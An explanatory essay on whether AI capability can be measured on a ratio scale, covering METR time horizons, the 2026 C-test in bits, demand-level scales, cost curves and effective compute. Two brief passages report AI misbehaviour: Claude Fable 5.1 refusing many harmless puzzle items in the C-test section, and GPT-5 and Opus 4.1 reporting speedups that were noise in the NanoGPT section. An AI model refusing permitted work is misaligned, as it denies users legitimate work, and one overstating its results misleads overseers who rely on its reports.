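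Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result is that α, each system's Rasch ability, can be converted into minutes that match METR's horizons almost perfectly. They took the abilities from the second version of their spline model and applied the formula 2^(*u* + *v*α), choosing *u* and *v* to make the match as close as possible. The R² was 0.996 on a logarithmic scale, and the match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the horizons from their own model.

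Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been estimating ability unintentionally. A system's α depends on its results on every task, short and long, whereas the flat stretch only affects tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Assuming a straight line therefore distorts the estimates of α only a little. It causes more error when METR converts α into minutes, because this step requires knowing which tasks have the matching difficulty. They conclude that if the relation between time and difficulty really bends, we shouldn't call METR's figures time horizons, although the figures may still be good measures of ability.

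The constant *v* affects the size of ratios in the same way as the power that the Rasch model left undetermined. Doubling *v* would square every ratio of minutes without changing any system's α. METR's ratios seem less arbitrary than ratios of odds because human working time appears to fix *v*. But if METR's figures are really abilities, working time fixes *v* only on average over the whole set of tasks. A set with a different mixture of lengths and difficulties would give a different *v*, and therefore different ratios for the same systems.

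Something like this may have happened when METR changed its tasks. On the first set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 8.5 minutes, a ratio of 16. On the second set, the same models had horizons of 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and describes the result as a slight change in the quantity it is estimating. The growth trend changed fairly little, but this ratio changed a lot, even allowing for the wide intervals around all four estimates. Both figures for GPT-4 also lie in the range where the time humans take is the worst guide to difficulty.

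### Whose hours?

The length of a task depends on who does it. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals who already know the project would take, because the people it hires start each task with little context. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code.

If METR's engineers were ten times as fast at every task, every horizon would be a tenth as long and the ratios between horizons would not change, just as if the unit had changed. But people's relative speeds can differ from task to task. Say an expert needs one hour for one task and four hours for another, while a novice needs two hours and 16. If model A has a 50% chance of completing the first task and model B has a 50% chance of completing the second, B's horizon is four times A's in expert hours but eight times A's in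 novice hours. The ratio stays the same with different people only if their relative speeds are the same on easy and hard tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined METR's data on human performance in November. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. It also ignores failed attempts. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes in an hour, the task counts as one hour long, which probably understates how hard it is for people in general. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

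The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for ratio claims because the doubling time depends on the ratios between systems' horizons, not their absolute lengths. If every reported horizon is 2.3 times too long, a system reported at ten hours has a true horizon of about 4.3 hours, which is still twice that of a system reported at five hours.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the ratios. The recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the measured gaps between strong and weak AI systems would be too small. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias but has asked for METR data that could settle the question.

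In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Comparisons between the newest systems, which attract the most attention, therefore depend most on estimates of how long people would take.

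### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Lewis argues that even if METR's figures are exactly right, they can't be proportional to capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes, which is 426 minutes longer. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be almost one and a half times as large as the whole advance from no AI to Opus 4.5, including the invention of computers, neural networks and language models.

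This isn't a peculiarity of one pair of models. Lewis gives several other examples:

- The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before it, at both 50% and 80% success.
- The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
- The midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 was roughly OpenAI's o3.

Noise explains some of this, since the wide interval for Opus 4.6 extends almost down to Opus 4.5's estimate. At 80% success, the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling will eventually produce the same pattern.

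Someone who thinks that capability is proportional to the horizon could accept all of these consequences. When something more than doubles in one step, it grows by more in that step than in its whole previous history. This is true of computing power too, and nobody doubts that computing power comes in multiples. A small change in a model's version number is also poor evidence that the improvement was small. Lewis's argument is best understood as a challenge to people who take the horizon as a measure of capability. They should be prepared to say that most of the progress in the history of AI happened within the last few months, which few people who say that AI is "twice as good" seem to mean.

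Lewis also offers an explanation of why horizons grow so fast. Perhaps the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − human ability)

On this view, each additional unit of difficulty makes a task take ten times as long. An adult who knows the multiplication tables can instantly answer a question that a child has to work out. That adult might need weeks with textbooks to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics could do in an afternoon, but we wouldn't normally say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

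There is some evidence for the formula. Psychologists find that the times people take to answer test questions are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and they often model ability as multiplying or dividing those times. METR's own results also look simple on a logarithmic scale, since each additional 6 percentage points in a system's overall score on METR's tasks goes with roughly one doubling of its horizon. A system that scores 70% therefore has about ten times the horizon of one that scores 50%. Lewis thinks that if two human programmers got those scores on the same test, we wouldn't call one ten times as capable as the other.

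If the formula is right and capability is measured in the same units as difficulty, doubling the horizon adds a fixed amount of capability, about 0.3 units. Capability then rises steadily while horizons grow exponentially. But the formula can't show that these are the right units. We could define difficulty as the time itself, so that a two-hour task is twice as difficult as a one-hour task, and the same human times and AI results would fit. Lewis accepts that both definitions fit and that our intuitions might be wrong, as they are when we hear a tenfold increase in the power of a sound as a moderate increase in loudness.

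### What an hour is worth

The best reply to Lewis is that employers pay for labour by the hour. If a contractor charges $100 an hour, a two-hour job costs twice as much as a one-hour job, even if it isn't twice as difficult. A system that can do jobs twice as long can replace a contractor on jobs that cost twice as much, so "twice as capable" might reasonably describe its economic usefulness.

This reply gives a good reason to prefer hours to their logarithm, but it applies to the value of one job, whereas a system's usefulness depends on all the jobs that people want done. Suppose one firm has 40 hours of work at each of four job lengths (half an hour, one hour, two hours and four hours), and another firm has ten jobs of each length. Assume for simplicity that a system completes every job up to its horizon and none beyond it.

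| System's horizon | Work it can do at the first firm | Work it can do at the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 hours | 15 hours |
| 2 hours | 120 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 hours | 160 hours | 75 hours |

Doubling the horizon from one hour to two makes the system 1.5 times as useful to the first firm and 2.3 times as useful to the second. At the first firm, each doubling adds the same 40 hours, so usefulness is linear in the logarithm of the horizon, as Lewis suggests capability might be. We would need to know how much work of each length the economy contains to turn a ratio of horizons into a ratio of usefulness.

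Real systems also fail on some tasks below their horizon, and someone has to find and fix the failures. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats on the gain. METR says that estimating how much an AI system with a given horizon speeds people up is far from trivial and would need much richer data, such as screen recordings of people at work.

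### Horizons on other work

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and answers that a program can check. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it was only weakly related to AI success, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of jobs.

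In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its agents' work inside the company. It estimated that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of not much more than two or three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success, using the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict their METR horizons. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in similar data from Google.

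Naam's comparison uses extrapolated METR horizons, so the exact factors deserve little weight. People at OpenAI also chose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved. Still, horizons are, unsurprisingly, much shorter on real research than on tidy tasks with automatic scoring.

Ratio claims would still hold if the gap were constant. If every system's horizon were 33 times as long on METR's tasks as on OpenAI's, a system with twice another's horizon on one set would have twice its horizon on the other. But according to Naam the gap is growing, because the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If a new system had four times its predecessor's horizon on METR's tasks but only twice on OpenAI's, the two multiples would imply different amounts of improvement, even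 though both compare times in hours, which have a true zero.

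## Can a unit be built from the difficulty of tasks themselves?

METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from which AI models do well on it. With both methods, the numbers for two systems depend partly on who else has attempted the tasks. Several researchers have tried to calculate difficulty from the task alone, which would also let them rate the difficulty of problems that nobody can solve yet.

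### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its total success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward in each environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a K of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

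This score doesn't depend on how any person or other AI system performs, and nobody has to choose the tasks. It has a natural zero, for an agent that never earns any reward. But no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers can only approximate the score. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs it.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a puzzle. Agent A earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the puzzle, while agent B earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the puzzle. On a machine that needs one bit to describe the maze and three bits to describe the puzzle, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.425, so B is 2.1 times as intelligent as A. On a machine that reverses these lengths, A is 2.1 times as intelligent as B.

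The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so complexities measured on two such machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference hardly matters if the complexities run into the millions, but Legg and Hutter's weights are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any agent a computer can run, however foolish, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine.

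### Program length and search

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, now called Kt, that includes it:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

A problem's Kt is the lowest sum, among all programs that produce its solution, of the program's length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. For example, if the best program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, Kt is 20 + 10 = 30 bits.

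The logarithm reflects how long it takes to search for the right program. There are about a million programs of 20 bits (2^20). Someone who can recognise a correct answer but doesn't know which program produces it could run each one for 1,024 (2^10) steps. That would take about 2^30 steps in total, and the exponent, 30, is the Kt. Levin showed that a search along these lines is the best general method for such problems up to a constant factor, although that factor is huge.

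In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this kind of complexity in the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. Each series had to have only one reasonable continuation. The series *a, b, b, c, c* would not qualify, because two rules of about the same length fit it. If each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, the next letter is *c*, but if every letter after *a* appears twice, it is *d*.

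### The C-test of October 2026

The original C-test used a very simple computer with no built-in knowledge of the world, so even the days of the week would need a long program. *Artificiality's First Exam*, which Hernández-Orallo published in October 2026, uses a language model as the reference machine instead. A program is a phrase in English, and its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to the phrase, given the sequence so far. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model uses to work out the answer.

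The test starts from the solutions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule and writes out its sequence, then applies the rule again without seeing the first result to check that the two match. It also writes rival rules that fit the first few terms but continue differently. An item stays in the test only if every rival needs clearly more bits than the true rule. The required margin is the fewest bits that can add an exception to a rule, about 21 bits for Qwen3-14B, the main reference machine. If a rival falls short of that margin, the item can reveal more terms. Finally, the reference machine must continue the sequence correctly with the help of some description, and the item's difficulty is the number of bits in the description that works with the fewest.

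One item mixes restaurant stars, tastes and days of the week, and begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". After 13 terms, four tastes have appeared. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" instead of giving the fifth taste, umami. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty, and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2 bits, for a total of 41.8 bits.

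A small model can set problems that much stronger models can't solve, because it has the answers in advance. Twelve models took the test, with three attempts at each item. An attempt counted as correct only if all of the next five terms were right. A model's ability is the number of bits at which a logistic curve fitted to its results crosses 50%.

| Model | Approximate ability in bits | Attempts correct |
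|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 150 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 143 | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 140 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 132 | 47% |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | under 10 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | under 10 | 9% |

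Bits predicted difficulty well. The models' average success rate fell from 82% on items below 50 bits to 10% on items above 190. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability correlated with index score at 0.87. Description length alone predicted success about equally well, so running time added almost nothing.

Some of the ability estimates probably understate what the models can do. GPT-5 nano used up its token allowance without answering on 73 of 213 attempts, and these counted as failures. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many items, perhaps because they resembled attempts to get around its safeguards, so other models supplied about two fifths of the replies under its name.

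### Twice the bits or one more bit

Suppose model A has an ability of 60 bits and model B has 120, so B's ability is twice A's in bits. A blind search takes 2^60 steps to solve a problem at A's level and 2^120 steps to solve one at B's level. If we measured ability in search steps, B would be 2^60 times as capable as A, or about a billion billion times, and a model with 61 bits would be twice as capable as A. Both measures fit the same results.

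The models in the table show how much the two measures differ. GPT-5.6 Sol has about 2.1 times as many bits as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the difference of 83 bits corresponds to about 10^25 times as much blind searching. Neither model searches blindly, so 10^25 isn't the ratio of the computing power they use.

Looking at how problems combine, as we did with rods, doesn't tell us whether to use bits or steps, because problems can be joined in more than one way. Take two unrelated problems of 30 bits each. If we can check each answer separately, we can solve one problem and then the other, which doubles the number of steps from 2^30 to 2^31, or 31 bits. If we can only check both answers together, like the two halves of a password, we have to search through every pair, which takes about 2^60 steps, or 60 bits. Steps add up in the first case and bits add up in the second, so "twice as difficult"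 is ambiguous until we say how the problems are joined.

### Three reference machines

If bits form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine should change only the unit. Hernández-Orallo checked this by calculating the twelve models' abilities with three reference machines: Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The results from different machines correlated at 0.985 or higher. He then fitted a straight line to each pair of machines, and the intercepts were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all statistically compatible with zero. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, as if its unit were smaller.

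Hernández-Orallo presents this as an empirical check on a possibility. It is encouraging, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

First, the test is small. Qwen3-14B certified 51 items, Phi-4-reasoning 38 and Qwen3-8B 32. Only ten items were above 190 bits on Qwen3-14B's scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of these on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate on items this hard could be from 3% to 56%. The three sets of abilities also come from the same answers to overlapping items, so a high correlation between them is less surprising than it would be with three separate tests.

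The abilities measured with Qwen3-8B also involve a lot of extrapolation. Its hardest item was at 190 bits, and the strongest models still solved most of its hard items, so their abilities, up to about 238 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, are estimates from extending the curves beyond the data. The figure of 1.46 depends partly on these estimates.

Anchoring may help produce the zero intercepts. When fitting each curve, Hernández-Orallo added two imaginary successes at zero bits for every real item. This assumes that zero means the same thing on all three machines, which is part of what the check is supposed to establish. It also makes it very hard for any model to get an ability below zero. This matters most for the two weakest models, because their abilities are close to zero on every machine and so keep the fitted lines near the origin. Without them, the intercepts were still compatible with zero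 but much less precise.

The anchor can't explain everything. Changing the number of imaginary successes, from none to twice as many as originally used, moved abilities on Qwen3-14B's scale by at most 6 bits. But the intercepts were only 1 to 7 bits from zero, so a shift of that size could matter. A better test would be to fit all three machines' curves without the anchor and compare the intercepts again.

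A more serious problem is that the ratio between two items' difficulties depends on the machine. If the machines differed only in their unit, this ratio would be the same on all of them. One item's difficulty was 97 bits on Qwen3-14B and 12 on Phi-4-reasoning, which could continue the sequence unaided. Another's was 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning. So the first item is eight times as hard as the second on Qwen3-14B but less than an eighth as hard on Phi-4-reasoning. Averaging over many items hides these differences, so the abilities can look proportional even though the difficulties aren't.

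The invariance theorem doesn't imply a ratio scale either. It puts a fixed limit on the difference between the complexities that two machines assign to an item, so if it applied here, their ratio would approach 1 for very complex items instead of staying at 1.46. In practice, a small language model may be unable to act as an interpreter for another one, in which case the theorem has little bearing on these results. The factor of 1.46 would then describe only two particular models on fairly short descriptions.

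### How independent are the bits?

The C-test comes closer than a capability index to measuring difficulty without test-takers. Adding a thirteenth model wouldn't change the difficulty of any item or the ability of the other twelve models. But the reference machine is an AI model, and every item's difficulty depends on what that model knows. A sequence that it can continue without an explanation has a description cost of zero, which doesn't mean the sequence has no difficulty. A stronger reference machine could continue more sequences unaided, so it would put more items near the bottom of the scale.

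Some items with high bit counts were hard only for the reference machine. Two of the ten items above 190 bits had descriptions that spelled out lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved these two on 61% and 78% of their attempts, but averaged 19% across all ten. The bit counts are also only upper limits, because the search may have stopped before finding a description with fewer bits.

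The opposite error is also possible. A rule such as "take the first byte of a standard hash" is short, but a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the rule can't be inferred from the sequence. Such an item could have a low bit count and still be too hard for every model. The test contained no such items, because the reference machines couldn't calculate hashes either.

Bits also depend on the kind of task. Every item asks for the next terms of a sequence, so even a perfect ratio scale would measure only how well a model finds patterns in sequences. We would need further evidence to judge how well it writes software or proves theorems.

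### Levels of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes what a question demands instead of calculating its difficulty from a program. Its 18 scales cover several kinds of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and two other features that make questions harder. Written guides describe questions at levels 0 to 4 and at "5+", which includes everything harder. For example, a well-known test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

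OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to label 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its labels correlated at 0.86 on average with levels that five people had agreed on. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

These abilities don't depend on other models' results, and they depend less than a test score does on the mix of questions. If we added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, Llama's average score would fall, but its success rate at each level would stay the same. But the top level, "5+", has no upper limit, so adding much harder questions to it would lower the success rate there and could change the ability. The fitted curves also assume that every model fails at level 20, and this assumption gets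 half of the total weight. An ability above 5 therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody has tested.

The designers intended ratio scales, with zero meaning no demand at all. But "twice the ability" would also require level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, and a verbal description of each level can't establish that. The Volume scale clearly fails because it is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so its zero depends on the unit of time. If we take base-10 logarithms of minutes, a 10-minute task is at level 1 and a 100-minute task is at level 2, twice as high. In seconds, the same tasks are at 2.78 and 3.78, a ratio of 1.36.

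The scales are much better at predicting results. The researchers trained a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict whether a given AI model would answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and how easy its answer was to guess. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model given the question's text and a second random forest given a numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives the probability that each method rates a question the AI model got right above one it got wrong, averaged over 15 AI models. Random guessing would score 0.5.

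| What the method had to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

This is strong evidence that the levels capture something general about difficulty, because they remain useful on benchmarks the method wasn't trained on, but it isn't evidence that they form a ratio scale. A random forest makes predictions by comparing numbers with thresholds, so it uses the order of the levels and almost nothing else. If we relabelled levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, its predictions would be practically the same, but a question originally at level 4 would have four times the demand of one originally at level 2, instead of twice.

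### Levels based on the world's population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to give the levels a common meaning by defining a question's level as the negative logarithm of the share of the world's population that could answer it. In base 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3.

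This scale has a natural zero where 100% of people succeed, since the success rate can't go higher. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every level by the same number, so the ratio of level 2 to level 1 remains two. But it is also true that only a tenth as many people can answer a level 2 question as a level 1 question. As with bits and search steps, the facts don't determine whether level 2 represents twice the ability or ten times the ability.

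Even the zero point differs between two formulas in the proposal. The second formula places every question half a level higher, so questions that 10% and 1% of people can answer are at levels 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 2. The ratio between their levels is then 1.67 instead of 2.

The original demand scales came with a rule of thumb that each level should be about ten times as rare as the one below. Romero and colleagues tested this using questions from school assessments and reasoning tests, and found large differences between scales. One extra level reduced the estimated share of people who could succeed by a factor of 32 for volume, 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and only 1.3 for spatial reasoning. For modelling other minds, the estimated share rose with level, probably because there were few questions at the higher levels. A model at level 4 in both attention and spatial reasoning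 therefore hasn't reached an equally rare level of ability in both.

Adjusting the base for each scale corrects the size of a level but not the zero. The fitted line for spatial reasoning implies that only a few per cent of people could answer questions with no spatial demand. This is an extrapolation, since the fit used only levels 1 to 5, but a ratio scale requires the line to be correct at zero.

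The estimates of what the world's population can do are also weak. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so language models estimated the success rates from the results of people who took the tests. To check this method, Romero and colleagues had language models estimate the results of a full group of test-takers from those of a subgroup. On a set of public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was 0.71 at best. Using each subgroup's own results as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.83. The models' estimates were especially poor for some countries with different curricula or cultures, such as Singapore and Egypt.

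Better data could fix these errors, but the scale would still depend on how many people can answer each question. Suppose A succeeds half the time on questions that 10% of people can answer, and B on questions that 1% can answer. A's level is then 1 and B's is 2, or twice A's. If better schooling tripled both shares, to 30% and 3%, the levels would be about 0.52 and 1.52. B's level would now be 2.9 times A's, although neither the systems nor the questions had changed.

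## Can cost, compute or labour supply the unit?

Money, computing power and working time all have a true zero and undisputed ratios. If we could express a system's capability as an amount of one of them, we might get a ratio scale without having to build one.

### Scores as a function of spending

An AI system often does better with more compute, because it can think for longer, check its work or try again. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure AI agents, METR therefore describes each system by a curve, *s*(*x*), which gives the system's score when someone spends *x* on it, in dollars, tokens or time.

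We can read such a curve in two directions. If we choose a budget and compare the scores, we get an ordinary benchmark result. If we choose a score and compare the budgets, we get the cost at a fixed score, and the ratio between two systems is then a ratio of dollars. Here are three invented systems:

| Share of tasks solved | Old | Cheap | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 40% | $16 | $4 | $2 |
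| 50% | $100 | $25 | $5 |
| 60% | Never | Never | $20 |

Cheap does everything that Old does for a quarter of the price, so "four times" describes the whole comparison. No single number describes Strong's advantage over Old, because Old costs twice as much as Strong at 20%, 8 times as much at 40% and 20 times as much at 50%. Old can't reach 60% at any price, so the multiple there is infinite. Cost doesn't give a single ranking of Cheap and Strong either, since Cheap costs less at 20% and Strong costs less at 40%.

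A single multiple exists only if one curve is the other with every cost changed by the same factor *k*:

*s*_new(*x*) = *s*_old(*kx*)

For Cheap and Old, *k* is 4, so a dollar spent on Cheap achieves what four dollars achieve with Old. On a graph with a logarithmic cost axis, the two curves have the same shape, and Cheap's lies a fixed distance to the left of Old's. METR points out that if every new generation of models shifted the curve this way, the size of the shift would be all we needed to know about ability. But a sideways shift doesn't change the maximum performance, so it can't describe a system that solves problems its predecessor couldn't solve however much was spent.

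Where the condition holds, rescaling the scores changes the ratios between them but leaves the multiple the same. If we square the share of tasks solved, or replace it with the odds of success, Old still costs four times as much as Cheap for the same result.

The multiple depends on whether we measure price, tokens, compute or waiting time. If Old's owner halves its price, the price ratio falls from four to two, although neither system has changed. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a large model uses more compute per token than a small one, so the token ratio need not match the ratio of compute or waiting time.

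The cost ratio between two systems can also depend on the task. Running more copies of a system is one way of spending more on it, and in the earlier example B was worth 1.4 copies of A on easy tasks but 2.7 on hard ones. So even if one run of each costs the same, B has no constant cost advantage over A.

### Cheaper models or models that can do more

Real generations of models look more like Strong than like Cheap. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, far more than testers usually allow. They also used existing results from a set of hacking challenges. They split the improvement from one generation to the next into reach (the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts), reliability (how consistently it solves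 the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes).

Newer models improved in reach on all six sets of tasks, in reliability on five and in efficiency on four. If they were only cheaper, efficiency would have improved and reach would have stayed the same. Efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, whereas later ones generally kept improving. That result comes from only 12 problems, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them.

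Newer models take on harder tasks, which need more tokens, but this does not seem to be the only reason they look inefficient. McFadyen and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

Infinite multiples are still somewhat suspect. A curve may level off because of how the testers ran the model, and McFadyen and colleagues used one simple setup throughout. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they didn't. Splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a success if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on that test from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same change lowered three of the newer models' scores. A spending curve therefore describes a system together with a way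 of spending the money, and a better way might let a model reach, at a finite cost, a score it never reached in the tests.

### Comparing systems with people

People have spending curves too, so we can compare an agent with human labour. METR defines human-relative cost as the cost of a person's work to reach a given score, divided by the agent's cost to reach the same score. If an engineer charges $2,500 for an improvement that an agent finds for $500, the human-relative cost is five. As with two AI systems, this ratio is the same at every score only if the two curves differ by a constant factor.

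METR's expenditure horizon covers the case where the curves of score against spending for an agent and a person don't differ by a constant factor. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. Agents tend to improve quickly at first and then stall, so they often do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. If the curves differed by a constant factor in cost, they would never cross, because one side would be cheaper at every score. A finite, positive horizon is therefore a sign that the agent is not worth any fixed multiple of a person.

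METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. An AI model's estimates of the work involved and interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human labour, which costs roughly $2,500. METR then let AI agents spend up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments.

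The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 found a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 found one of about 1%. Because Opus 4.1 found no real speedup, we can't get a finite figure from these runs for how many times cheaper Opus 4.8 is than Opus 4.1 at finding a 1% speedup.

The horizons of the two best agents depended heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

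| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8 as a multiple of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.75 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.5 |

METR expected the ratios between agents' horizons to stay the same when the human cost changed, which they would if every agent had the same proportional returns to spending. The last column shows that the ratio changed here, and at the lowest human cost even the agents' order changed. Each agent's results are the same in every row.

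Human labour isn't a stable unit even within this one contest. METR estimates that a 1% speedup cost about $200 of labour in the early months, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, and $2,500 later. An agent that found a 1% speedup would therefore have replaced over ten times as much paid work later as in the early months.

The horizon is also a poor measure of how much money an agent saves. Suppose one agent finds a 1% speedup for $500, another finds it for $2,400, and neither finds anything else. If a person would charge $2,500 for the same speedup, both agents have a horizon of $2,500, but the first saves $2,000 and the second saves $100. METR notes that the saving reflects economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but is harder to estimate.

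### As good as ten times the compute

Training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model, is another possible unit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers adjust it for better algorithms or data. If a new training recipe reaches a given level of capability with a tenth of the compute the old recipe needs, a model made with the new recipe is as good as one made with the old recipe and ten times the compute. Researchers therefore multiply the new model's actual compute by ten to get its "effective compute".

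This is cost at a fixed score again, with the cost of making the model in place of the cost of running it. In training experiments, the score is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss can't fall below a certain floor, and above that floor it tends to follow a power law:

loss above the floor = *a* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is compute, while *a* and α depend on the recipe. A recipe needs (*a*/*L*)^(1/α) of compute to get within *L* of the loss floor. If two recipes have the same α, the ratio of the compute they need is the same at every loss, but if one has a larger α, its advantage grows with scale.

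In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times to reach a lower one, so the ratio grew with scale. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave factors that hardly changed with scale. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9.

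These experiments used very small models. Epoch AI finds the argument fairly persuasive but objects that the results for today's models come from extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and colleagues considered the same possibility for the Epoch Capabilities Index but left testing it to future work.

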